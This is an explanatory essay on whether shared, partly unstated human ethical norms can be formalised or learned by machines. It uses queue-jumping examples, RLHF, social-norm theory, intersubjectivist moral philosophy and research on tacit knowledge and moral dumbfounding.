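# Can the shared, only partly stated norms of human ethics be formalised so that machines can learn them?

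## What it would mean to formalise ethics for a machine

Machine ethics is research that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. A neighbouring field, AI alignment, tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. Both depend on how much of what people know about right and wrong can be put into a form that needs no human interpretation, a question philosophers were discussing long before computers existed. To formalise a subject, in the strict sense, is to express it in a symbolic system or as a computable function, so that verdicts follow without further judgement. The rules of chess have this form, so a program can determine whether a move is legal. Ethics has not been formalised in this way, and people disagree about whether it could be.

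Even a norm as small as not jumping the queue is difficult to formalise. Almost everyone knows it, and it exists only between people, since a customer alone in a shop can neither keep it nor break it. It also has exceptions. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives several from a deli. A customer who has dropped his spoon can probably ask for another without queuing again, and so can someone who only wants tap water. Someone who wants another soda probably cannot, even if serving it takes no longer than serving the water. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which tested language models on cases of this kind, includes a person who got an apple and found it rotten. A customer who faints is another exception. Most readers could think of many more cases and judge nearly all of them, yet nobody has produced a complete list or a way of telling that a list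 is complete.

The rule about queues is a social norm, meaning a rule that people prefer to follow as long as enough others follow it and expect them to. A value is what such a norm protects or promotes, in this case fairness and perhaps other people's time. A verdict is a judgement on one case, such as that this man may ask for his spoon. A principle is a general statement that connects features of cases with verdicts, such as "serve people in the order they arrived".

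### Three meanings of "formalise"

In its most demanding sense, formalising ethics means writing it down. Ethics is codifiable if a finite set of principles links descriptions of cases, in non-moral terms, to moral verdicts. For the queue, a promising candidate is "you may go to the front only if you are not asking for what the queue is for". Awad and colleagues sorted 25 scenarios by roughly this rule. It gets the spoon, the water and the soda right, but it gives the wrong answer in other cases. A diabetic who urgently needs sugar wants to buy something, so under the rule she must go to the back. A man with a string of questions about next week's catering order is not buying anything today, so he may go to the front. People's approval of queue-jumping also varied by degrees across the scenarios, whereas a simple rule would predict all or nothing. Adding an exception such as "unless the need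 is urgent enough" leaves somebody to decide what is enough, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

A weaker claim is that a computable function from cases to verdicts exists. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the person is ill and whether she has already waited, capture everything relevant about a queue case. Then there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible cases. If each has a verdict, a table of all the verdicts exists, even if nobody knows what it contains. That table is a computable function, because a program can look up the row for any case. Each verdict could be a yes or no, or the share of people who would approve.

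The existence of a function does not imply that anyone could write down principles that capture it. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different yes-or-no tables of this size, and a text of $k$ binary digits can single out at most one of $2^k$, so nearly all the tables have no description much shorter than the table itself. The human verdicts on queues presumably do have a shorter description, since people handle new cases with brains of finite size and often agree, but how short is an open question. The example also makes the large assumptions that someone has picked the right twenty features and that a given group at a given time has one settled response to each case.

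A finite principle can also settle every case in theory without giving a machine a way to compute the answers. "Do whatever leaves everyone, taken together, best off" fits on one line, but Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) observe in *Why Machine Ethics?* that principles like this appear to be computationally intractable, because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless. No procedure at all can fully carry out the short instruction "Start a program if and only if it will eventually stop", because a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 rules out any general method for telling which programs stop.

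The remaining meaning has become the most important in practice. Developers can show a system many judged cases and train it until it judges new ones as people do. In this sense, a norm is learnable if a learner can recover it from a finite number of examples well enough to get new cases right. A norm may not be learnable even if there is a function that gives the right verdict for every case. If a table has 25 rows, each with a yes-or-no verdict, and the learner sees only 24 of the verdicts, two possible tables still fit, and they differ only in the missing row. Whatever makes the learner prefer one of them must come from outside the examples.

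When training succeeds, it does so without anyone having written a principle. The trained system is a computable function, stored as a very long list of numbers. The list is finite, so in a limited sense the norm has been written down. But the list contains none of the statements that codifying ethics was meant to supply, ones that a person could read, dispute or apply to a customer with a dropped spoon.

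Formalising ethics for a machine also raises the question of what counts as success. *Why Machine Ethics?* describes a "Moral Turing Test", in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with identifying references removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. Allen and colleagues note the worry that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard. Awad and colleagues similarly present their study as descriptive ethics, which concerns what people think is right rather than what is right.

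### How developers train a language model

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. This text includes complaints about queue-jumpers, advice on manners and stories in which somebody lets a frantic traveller through. The model can learn the regularities in such passages even though nobody has labelled them as moral.

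Initial training produces a base model, which continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a base model treating an instruction as a passage to complete. Given "May I go to the front to ask for a spoon?", the model might answer it or produce three more questions in the same style. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to follow instructions.

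Then human ratings come in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, annotators compare several responses to the same prompt and rank them. Developers use these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual assumption behind this step, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, then

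$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, annotators should be equally likely to prefer either. With a one-point lead, they should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the annotators' actual choices. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, while limiting how much it can change so that it does not lose its command of language. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

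An annotator never has to state a rule. She only has to prefer "yes, just ask the cashier" to "no, go to the back of the line", which is why the method looks so well suited to norms that people follow more easily than they explain. Its weakness is that the score is a proxy for the true objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference training as often relying on such proxies and on noisy data, and contrasts it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a more recent method for domains where a program can check the answer. A program may be able to check a proof or a piece of code, but an answer about the spoon can be checked only against what people think, or ought to think.

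Developers can also start from written principles. They draw up a list, called a constitution, and have the model use it to criticise and revise its own responses.

### Top-down and bottom-up methods

Well before these models existed, Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005) divided approaches to machine ethics into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and the labels remained in use. In a top-down design, engineers encode an ethical theory or a set of rules for the machine to apply. Wallach (2007), in a lecture on what he called machine morality, included utilitarianism in this category, along with every system of duties from the Ten Commandments to Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. In a bottom-up design, the machine arrives at acceptable behaviour through something like evolution, childhood development or learning from examples.

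Vishwanath and Slavkovik point out in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025) that rules cannot cover every possible scenario, and that a designer who relies on learning has no control over what the machine learns. Wallach stressed that systems of duties also need some way to rank duties that conflict. Awad and colleagues expect both top-down and bottom-up systems to struggle with exceptions. A top-down system errs when its rule is too general for an unusual case. A bottom-up system errs when the case that deserves an exception looks very different from anything in its training examples. If the programmers never thought of a customer fainting, and no one faints in the training data, either kind of system may fail to make an exception when a customer does faint.

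Hybrids are supposed to combine the strengths of top-down and bottom-up approaches. The division is still in use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies it to current systems, with Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human moral annotations, as its bottom-up case. But the division fits present-day language models rather loosely. A constitution is top-down in origin, since people choose its principles beforehand, but the model that applies the word "fair" in it learned to use that word bottom-up, from examples. The labels are probably more useful for parts of a system than for whole systems.

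### What to encode, and how

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides value alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part, which the discussion so far has concerned, is how to build chosen values or principles into a machine so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that the two parts can be kept completely separate, with engineers first building a machine that will accept any values and others loading the right ones later. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise total reward over time, which suits moral theories that also maximise something. It suits rights and fixed constraints less well, because they are meant to hold even when breaking them would raise the total.

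Queueing is an example. Suppose that three customers arrive in order, with requests that take ten minutes, four minutes and one minute. Served in that order, they wait 0, 10 and 14 minutes, a total of 24. Served in the reverse order, they wait 0, 1 and 5 minutes, a total of 6. An agent that earns reward for reducing total waiting time will learn to serve the shortest requests first, whatever the order of arrival. Its designers can add a penalty for serving people out of turn, but then they must also specify when the penalty doesn't apply, which is the same problem raised by the cases of the spoon and the diabetic.

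Gabriel argues that learning from human behaviour still requires a normative choice, even though no programmer has to choose the machine's values directly. Somebody has to decide whose behaviour to learn from, which data to use and whom to leave out, and the people in the data could be mistaken. A system trained at a bus stop where everyone shoves would learn to shove. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, makes the dependence on a chosen standard part of his definition of ethicality. He measures an agent's ethicality relative to a moral standard X, and it rises with the proportion of the agent's behaviour that is consistent with X. A perfect score is no evidence that X is right. Baum asks only that someone be able to defend X within a seriously discussed moral theory, a weak requirement that rival standards can meet at the same time.

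### Two premises about ethics

Many doubts about formalising ethics rest on two claims. The first is that ethics is intersubjective, meaning that it depends on relations between people, such as shared expectations and the need to justify oneself to others, rather than on one person's attitudes alone or on facts independent of everyone's attitudes. The second is that people have put only part of it into words. The queue fits both claims, but that doesn't settle whether the rest of ethics does. Someone could also accept either claim and reject the other.

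People can only partly state their ethical norms, which looks like an obstacle because engineers work from specifications. They are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, as Allen and colleagues put it in *Why Machine Ethics?*, but moral behaviour has no clear task specification. If people cannot state a norm, engineers cannot program it directly, nor can they fully check the result without a complete list of exceptions. This is a direct problem for writing ethics down as principles, but much less obviously one for training, which does not require stated norms. A good deal depends on whether the unstated part has a pattern that examples can convey.

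The intersubjective premise raises a separate problem, which would remain even if everyone could put their norms fully into words. It casts doubt on the assumption that there is a fixed set of norms to copy. No single person's preferences amount to the norm about queues, so a perfect model of one customer would not contain it, and it cannot be measured apart from what people expect of each other. Those expectations differ between groups and change over time, so a table of verdicts would need to specify when and where it applied. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 research articles, similarly defines value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, which is hard to reconcile with loading values only once. It adds that such agents may shape human values as well as act on them. If enough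 people send a robot to stand in line for them, what the others in the line expect of a queue may well change.

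## Ethics as something held between people

The claim that ethics is intersubjective, and so depends on relations between people, has several rivals. One is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or agrees. Julian's Harvard dissertation, *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy* (2017), splits realism into the claim that there are moral facts and the claim that these facts do not depend on people's moral attitudes and practices. Nihilists reject the first claim, while Julian accepts it and rejects the second. He avoids the word "realism" because it suggests that morality could be real only if it did not depend on what people think.

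Individual subjectivism makes morality depend on each person's own attitudes. If a man sincerely approves of pushing into a queue, the only standard that applies to him permits it, and the woman he pushes past can only report that she feels otherwise. An intersubjectivist thinks her complaint appeals to a standard that neither of them can settle alone. Julian points out that money works in a similar way. A $10 bill is worth ten dollars because people believe others will accept it, and they act on that belief. It keeps its value even if one customer stops believing this.

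A norm is also different from the average of what individuals think. Suppose ten people are waiting in a shop. Each privately thinks a customer with one quick question should be able to go straight to the front, but believes the other nine would be furious. Nobody goes to the front, and anyone who tried might hear objections from people who secretly agreed with her. The average attitude favours the exception, but the norm doesn't allow it, because everyone expects the others to object. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), describes the same pattern, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, with the veil. Where many women dislike wearing one, each may still wear it because she believes others think she ought to, and may take the veils around her as a sign of everyone else's devotion.

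The claim that ethics is intersubjective can be about what norms are or about why anyone should obey them. The descriptive thesis is that norms exist as shared expectations. The justificatory thesis is that a norm binds people because they can demand that others follow it and can justify the demand to them. The justificatory thesis needs a separate argument, because someone can accept the descriptive thesis without it. An anthropologist can accept that a norm of blood revenge exists as a shared expectation without supposing that anyone ought to take revenge, and a moral realist can accept that queueing norms exist in the same way.

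### Norms as shared expectations

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people want to fit in with one another and can do so in more than one way. Some groups greet each other with a handshake, some with a bow and some with a kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if everybody does it. For Lewis, a regularity is a convention when people conform to it, expect others to conform, and prefer to conform if others do, and when a different regularity would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives eating, sleeping and breathing as examples of regularities that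 are not conventions; people would do these things whatever others did.

Whether customers take numbered tickets or stand in a line is a convention in Lewis's sense, because nobody gains by standing in line when everyone else has a ticket. But a customer who pushes in does gain, at other people's expense, so the rule against pushing in cannot be just a solution to a coordination problem. Lewis's account may not require two people. *Convention for One Thought* argues that conventions can also coordinate a person's past and future selves, as when someone always leaves her keys in the same bowl. If so, matching expectations are not enough to explain why breaking a norm can wrong somebody else.

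Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. On her definition, a rule such as "wait your turn" is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to queues and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- **Empirical expectations.** The person believes that enough others follow the rule.
- **Normative expectations.** She believes that enough others expect her to follow it, in the sense that they think she ought to. Some people must also believe that the others might reward or punish them.

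The preference for following a social norm has to be conditional on what other people do and think. Bicchieri brushes her teeth every morning and would continue if most people stopped, so her brushing is a habit and not a social norm. Someone who waits her turn because of a norm would stop waiting if she found that nobody else waited, or that nobody minded people pushing in.

A social norm changes what people want to do. Suppose two customers reach a counter together and each can wait politely or push in. The table ranks the four outcomes for one customer from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), using Bicchieri's orderings for a self-interested person and for a norm follower.

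| This customer | The other customer | Ranking if self-interested | Ranking if a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 3 | 4 |
| pushes in | waits | 4 | 2 |
| pushes in | pushes in | 2 | 3 |
| waits | pushes in | 1 | 1 |

A self-interested customer does better by pushing in, whether the other waits (4 against 3) or pushes in (2 against 1). Two such customers are in a prisoner's dilemma: both push in and get their third-best outcome, although each would prefer that both had waited. A norm follower wants to wait if the other waits (4 against 2) and to push in if the other pushes in (3 against 1). Two norm followers therefore have two stable outcomes, an orderly queue and a scrum, and each is stable because everyone expects it.

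Her choice depends on the probability $q$ she assigns to the other customer waiting. If we treat the rankings as amounts, waiting is worth $4q + (1-q)$ and pushing in is worth $2q + 3(1-q)$, so she waits when $q$ is above one half. Different amounts would change the threshold but not remove it. A few conspicuous queue-jumpers could therefore destroy a norm that nearly everyone wanted to keep, by lowering people's estimates of $q$.

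On this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody is following it, as long as enough people would follow it under the right conditions. People can prevent those conditions from arising. Bicchieri's example comes from Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, though later anthropologists disputed his portrait of them. Turnbull reported that they repaired leaking roofs at night so that neighbours could not offer help that would have to be returned. Somebody who recorded only behaviour would miss the norm of reciprocity that explains the night-time repairs.

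Shared expectations can also support exceptions. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) models a queue that no manager controls, in which customers decide whether to push in and whether to let others do so. Customers are alike in the long run, but on a given day one may have an urgent or very short request. If they meet only once, as in an overnight line for tickets, first come, first served is the only order that can last, because a customer who lets someone in waits longer and gets nothing in return.

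If the same customers keep meeting, and care enough about the future, they can sustain a norm that lets urgent or quick requests go first. Suppose a woman loses $6 for every minute she waits and needs two minutes at the counter, while the man ahead of her loses $1 a minute and needs four. If he goes first, her wait costs $24. If she goes first, his costs $2. He lets her go first because next week he may be the one in a hurry. The threat that everyone will go back to strict order, which is worse for all of them in the long run, deters false claims of urgency. This is one explanation for why queueing has different exceptions in different places even when people's values are the same.

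Allon and Hanany assume that people follow a norm only when it is in their interest. A field experiment they cite, by Felix Oberholzer-Gee, gives reason to doubt that assumption. He offered people in queues up to $10 to let a stranger in. Most agreed, and higher offers made them more likely to, but only a small minority took the money. Perhaps people read the offer as a sign of how badly the stranger needed to get ahead, and thought it wrong to profit from that need.

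### Children, harm and authority

Bicchieri does not think all of ethics fits her definition of social norms. She would feel repugnance at killing someone even in a world without rules or rights, and she holds that other people's conformity is not normally a good reason to obey a moral rule. In her terms, moral norms demand an unconditional commitment. She counts norms of justice and fairness as social norms, since their value depends on widespread conformity. She also concedes that a person in a community where murder happened daily might eventually commit it without remorse, so even commitments that feel unconditional can depend on what others do.

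The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues investigated whether children make this distinction. From the 1970s onwards, they told children about one child hitting another or taking her things, and about breaches of school rules, such as calling a teacher by her first name. They then asked whether the act would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it or the teacher allowed it. Even preschool children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts, but that breaking a school rule was acceptable if the teacher allowed it. They also treated hitting as more serious, and as wrong in other schools. Turiel concluded that children understand morality, which concerns harm, rights and justice, as a separate domain from convention.

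Turiel's experiments vary only what an authority says or what rule a school has. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that children take morality to be whatever those in charge decide, but they count much less against an intersubjective account of harm, in which morality consists in what people owe one another. A child who thinks that hitting stays wrong when the teacher allows it may be relying on the victim's claim not to be hit. That claim would still be a relation between people, even though the teacher has no power to waive it.

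In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. They pointed out that earlier studies relied heavily on the kinds of harm that happen in a playground, and they asked adults about other kinds. In one pair of scenarios, a ship's officer has a sailor whipped, either three hundred years ago, when this was common practice, or in the present. Another pair concerns the physical abuse of soldiers in mock interrogations, with or without a Pentagon order forbidding it. Many more people accepted the harm when custom or authority allowed it, the response Turiel had associated with convention. Shaun Nichols had already found results in the other direction. People in his research judged disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting into one's glass at dinner, to be wrong even if the host permitted them.

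Defenders of Turiel have replied that people may accept the whipping or the mock interrogation because they do not see it as unjust, perhaps because the soldiers volunteered or stood to benefit from the training. In that case people would be distinguishing injustice from other things, and harm would be only a rough guide to injustice. Alternatively, the difference may lie in how strongly people feel. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* entry describes theories on which people often judge from gut feeling, and the degree of emotion may explain why some matters seem serious and "moral" while others seem merely conventional. On present evidence, it would be risky to sort norms into two groups and treat only those about manners as dependent on what people expect, because expectations also seem to affect judgements about harm where the harm is common practice.

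### The standing to make a demand

Bicchieri says that people may follow a norm because they fear punishment, want to please, or accept others' expectations as legitimate. Accepting an expectation as legitimate gives them a reason to comply even when nobody is watching. She adds that guilt and resentment make sense only when somebody has violated a legitimate expectation. It is irrational to resent a faulty computer, but reasonable to resent a seller who knew about the fault and kept quiet. Her definition of a norm does not explain what makes an expectation legitimate, and the justificatory thesis is an attempt to do so.

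Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) looks for the answer in what people do when they make demands on each other. Suppose a bus passenger is standing on a woman's foot. She could tell him that pain is bad and that he is well placed to reduce it. Any bystander could offer him that reason, and it would apply equally to any other pain he could relieve as easily. She could instead demand that he get off her foot. He then has a reason that depends on her authority to make the demand, and he is answerable to her if he ignores it. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal, because they arise between an "I" and a "you".

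A threat would also get the man to move, but by making a demand she asks him to move because he owes it to her. Darwall argues that she must therefore assume that she has the authority to ask this of him, and that he can recognise her authority and act on it without being forced. Darwall holds that to treat an act as morally wrong is to treat people as accountable for it in this way, and that anyone who does so is committed to an authority that all persons share simply as persons.

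The step to equal authority is the most doubtful part of the argument. A sergeant who orders a private to clean his boots assumes that the private can understand and obey an order, but hardly that the private may give him one. Darwall would say that the sergeant addresses the private as someone who can freely accept a legitimate order and answer for disobeying it, and that this grants the private a basic standing. Perhaps it does, but being answerable for disobedience doesn't seem to give the private the standing to hold the sergeant accountable in return.

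Julian takes over the idea that persons are essentially "second-persons" and tries to explain where the authority comes from. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People want the good opinion of others partly for its own sake. To want someone's good opinion is also to treat her as a competent judge, which gives her a kind of authority.
2. Respect is one form of good opinion. Esteem ranks people by qualities such as beauty or skill, whereas people expect respect simply because they are persons, and they look for it in how others act towards them.
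3. People hold one another accountable by expecting this respect and resenting its absence.
4. To be a person, in the ordinary social sense, is to have the capacity for such relationships, so taking part in them is not optional for human beings in the way that playing basketball is.
5. A moral claim appeals to the authority that people grant one another within these relationships, and the authority exists because they grant it.

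Julian concludes that moral normativity, the binding force of moral claims, is something people create and maintain together.

He supports the third step by comparing two ways of losing a pizza. In one, a man trips and drops it in a puddle; in the other, a stranger slaps it out of his hands and walks off laughing. The man loses the pizza either way, but in the second case he will probably mind the disrespect more than the loss. Queues provide some independent evidence. Allon and Hanany cite a study by Marie Helweg-Larsen and Barbara LoMonaco of an overnight line for concert tickets, where breaches of the line's norms upset people even when they made no difference to what anyone got.

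The fourth step is partly a matter of definition. Other philosophers define a person without mentioning morality. Harry Frankfurt, for example, defined persons as beings who care which of their own desires they act on. Julian replies that he could call his subject "social persons" and the argument would work just as well. That seems fair, but then the step shows only how deeply human beings are involved in holding each other accountable. Julian also limits his claim to the paradigm case of dealings between persons. He sets aside duties to animals and young children, who cannot grant authority in return, though a complete theory would have to include those duties.

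The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. A realist can accept everything Julian says about respect and resentment and still maintain that people resent the stranger because he did something independently wrong. Julian argues that shared practices clearly can create obligations, as they do between friends, and that this picture makes sense of moral experience without adding mysterious facts to the natural world. He does not claim to derive an "ought" from psychological facts. He argues separately that the usual reasons for believing in mind-independent moral facts are weak, because the processes that make the belief attractive are unreliable. These arguments make intersubjectivism a reasonable competitor to realism, but they do not refute realism. A reader who finds independent moral facts no more mysterious than mathematical ones has little reason to switch.

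### When a whole society agrees and is wrong

Realists object that pillaging would be wrong even if everyone thought it permissible. They add that whole societies have agreed on practices such as slavery, and that if morality rested on agreement, those societies could not have been mistaken.

The objection doesn't affect the descriptive thesis, since a bad norm is still a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular, and anyone who wants to abolish one must be able to recognise that it exists. The objection is a more serious problem for the justificatory thesis, which is meant to explain when a norm really binds.

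Julian first replies that intersubjectivism describes what people are doing when they make moral claims, and does not imply that a belief becomes true when enough people share it. People can make moral claims badly by deceiving themselves, favouring their own interests, reasoning poorly, failing to imagine other people's lives or believing false things about them. Most people who deny respect to some group also accept general commitments that require it, and they justify the exception with mistakes, such as false beliefs about the group's intelligence. They are then wrong by standards they already hold. People can thus criticise a shared practice by its own standards, much as mathematicians who all accept a faulty proof are wrong by the rules of proof they share.

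This answers the objection for many historical cases. It works less well for a society whose members are consistent and well informed about the facts but do not grant some people the standing to complain. Julian discusses people who have come to see themselves as inferior and so make no claims on those above them. He says such poisonous environments may prevent people from realising their full potential as persons. That would be a loss, but if authority exists only where people grant it, it is not obvious whom their superiors have wronged.

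An intersubjectivist could respond by appealing to what people could justify to one another under fairer conditions, as T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas do in different ways. The slave then has a complaint whether or not anyone recognises it. But the answer now depends on a fact about what people could justify, which might hold even if nobody in that society believed it, so the view is much closer to realism. Intersubjectivists seem to face a trade-off. Tying morality more closely to the relations people actually have makes a stable injustice harder to condemn, while idealising those relations more makes people's actual expectations a poorer guide to what morality requires. The difficulty is greatest for a moral reformer, who makes a claim before others have agreed to recognise it.

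### What a learner would have to observe

A machine needs to learn about shared expectations even if moral realism is true. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that moral permissibility is only part of what an AI system has to get right. Talking far too loudly in public may be morally permissible but socially unacceptable, and whether someone may stand in the middle of an escalator depends on several kinds of norm. They also think nobody can currently be certain whether mind-independent reasons exist, because reasonable people disagree so deeply about it.

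On the descriptive thesis, the learner has to recover a relation among people, which data about separate individuals can miss. Bicchieri cites a study of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A model trained only on what the landlords said they would do themselves would learn that unmarried couples were welcome everywhere. It would miss each landlord's belief that half the others disagreed, which could easily affect what a landlord said in public or what a couple dared to ask.

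Preference training has a similar gap. An annotator who prefers one answer about a queue might be reporting her own taste, what she thinks most people do, or what she thinks others would hold against her. The comparison looks the same in each case. Often the three agree, and the ambiguity does no harm. In the shop with ten secretly tolerant customers, though, ratings of private opinion would teach the machine to send people with quick questions to the front, and the customers would react angrily.

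Researchers could collect the missing information by using Bicchieri's conditions to ask people separately what they do, what they think others do, what they think others believe they ought to do, and whether they would act differently if those beliefs changed. They could also observe who gets told off. Pretraining text may also be a better source than isolated ratings, because it contains people complaining, apologising and making excuses to one another.

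If the justificatory thesis is correct, even a complete record of expectations would not capture all of ethics. In Bicchieri's example of the veil, a machine that had learned what everyone expected would tell each woman that she ought to wear one. It would need different evidence to find out whether anyone could justify that demand to her, including what the women would say if they knew how many of the others disliked the veil too.

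## Moral knowledge that people cannot fully state

People leave norms unstated for different reasons, and each reason creates a different problem for a developer. Sometimes nobody has needed to state the norm. Few shops put up a sign telling customers not to climb over one another to reach the counter, though any customer could write one. Sometimes people can apply a norm but cannot explain how they do it. They let a customer who dropped his spoon go to the front of the line and send back one who wants another soda, but they cannot give a rule that separates the two and also works for the next case. Sometimes people have not settled what the norm requires. If someone sends a robot to hold her place in line, there may be no right answer yet.

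Tacit knowledge, strictly speaking, is knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but cannot fully put into words. Of these examples, only the spoon and the soda involve it. A developer who wants the norm about climbing can ask people and write down what they say. For the spoon and the soda, she would have to collect people's verdicts and hope that these have a pattern a machine can learn. Neither method would settle the case of the robot, because people would first have to decide the question, as judges do when a statute leaves one open.

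Tacit knowledge can be hard to tell from guesswork, since people might say "I can't explain it, it's just different" in either case. Agreement between people helps somewhat to distinguish them. If fifty people independently give the same verdict but can't explain it, they probably share some knowledge. If they split evenly, there may be nothing settled to know.

### How knowledge can be tacit

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave tacit knowledge its name, summed it up in the slogan "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical discussion of the idea, points out that the slogan could mean either that people cannot say everything they know at one moment or that they could never say all of it.

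Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued in 1949 that acting intelligently cannot always depend on consulting a rule first, because consulting a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. If doing it well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. This shows that some ability must always be exercised without consulting a rule. It does not show that any particular ability is impossible to describe, since a cook who never looks at a recipe may still be able to write one.

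The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge according to what prevents people from stating it. He calls it relational when people could state it but have not, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what somebody else needs to hear. In the 1970s he studied scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that nobody succeeded using written sources alone. A lead at the top of the device had to be short, and early builders got this right by copying existing lasers, without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew about the lead, this was not knowledge at all. The objection seems fair, though the example also shows that copying can pass on something no one involved could have taught. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins says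 that relational knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. The norm about climbing over other customers is tacit in this relational sense.

Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for the curve a cyclist must take to correct a given lean at a given speed. No person can ride by calculating this curve, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins concludes that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* replies that the robot's success would not change what the human cyclist knows. Both points matter for machine ethics, because a machine may be able to do what people do even if people cannot say how they do it.

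Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of language, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. Cycling in traffic also depends on it, because a rider has to know when drivers will expect her to give way, and this varies from place to place. Collins argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He adds that a future scientific explanation of social life might change this.

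Collective knowledge connects the two premises about ethics, that it depends on relations between people and that people have stated only part of it. What counts as an acceptable loaf, or a good enough reason to go to the front of a queue, depends on what other people will accept, whereas the physics of balancing a bicycle would be the same if there were only one cyclist in the world. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) explains Collins's view that the brains of people in a society are connected somewhat like the neurones in one brain. A customer learns to judge queues by taking part in them, and if other people's expectations changed while she was away, she would start making mistakes even though she had forgotten nothing.

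Collins's claim is a forecast rather than a proof. The fluency of current language models is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because training a model on text doesn't require anyone to state the rules of the language. The models are better evidence that a machine can acquire some collective knowledge than that anyone can write it down.

### Verdicts without reasons

The best-known study of how often people make moral judgements they cannot explain is *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). The researchers interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about stories that included one about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer playing devil's advocate reminded students who condemned the siblings that nobody had been harmed.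 At first 20% of the students said what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% still disapproved, and some said they could not explain why but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "moral dumbfounding", meaning that a person stubbornly keeps a judgement despite being puzzled and having no reasons to support it.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons and that the interview had ruled them out. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings kept their secret scored 83 on average, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer scored about 25, and the claim that nothing bad would come of it scored 20.

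Royzman and colleagues then ran a version of the original interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 21 changed their verdict when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, but they dropped most of their reasons. They had each chosen about two from a printed list beforehand, and afterwards they chose 0.28 on average. Fifteen endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

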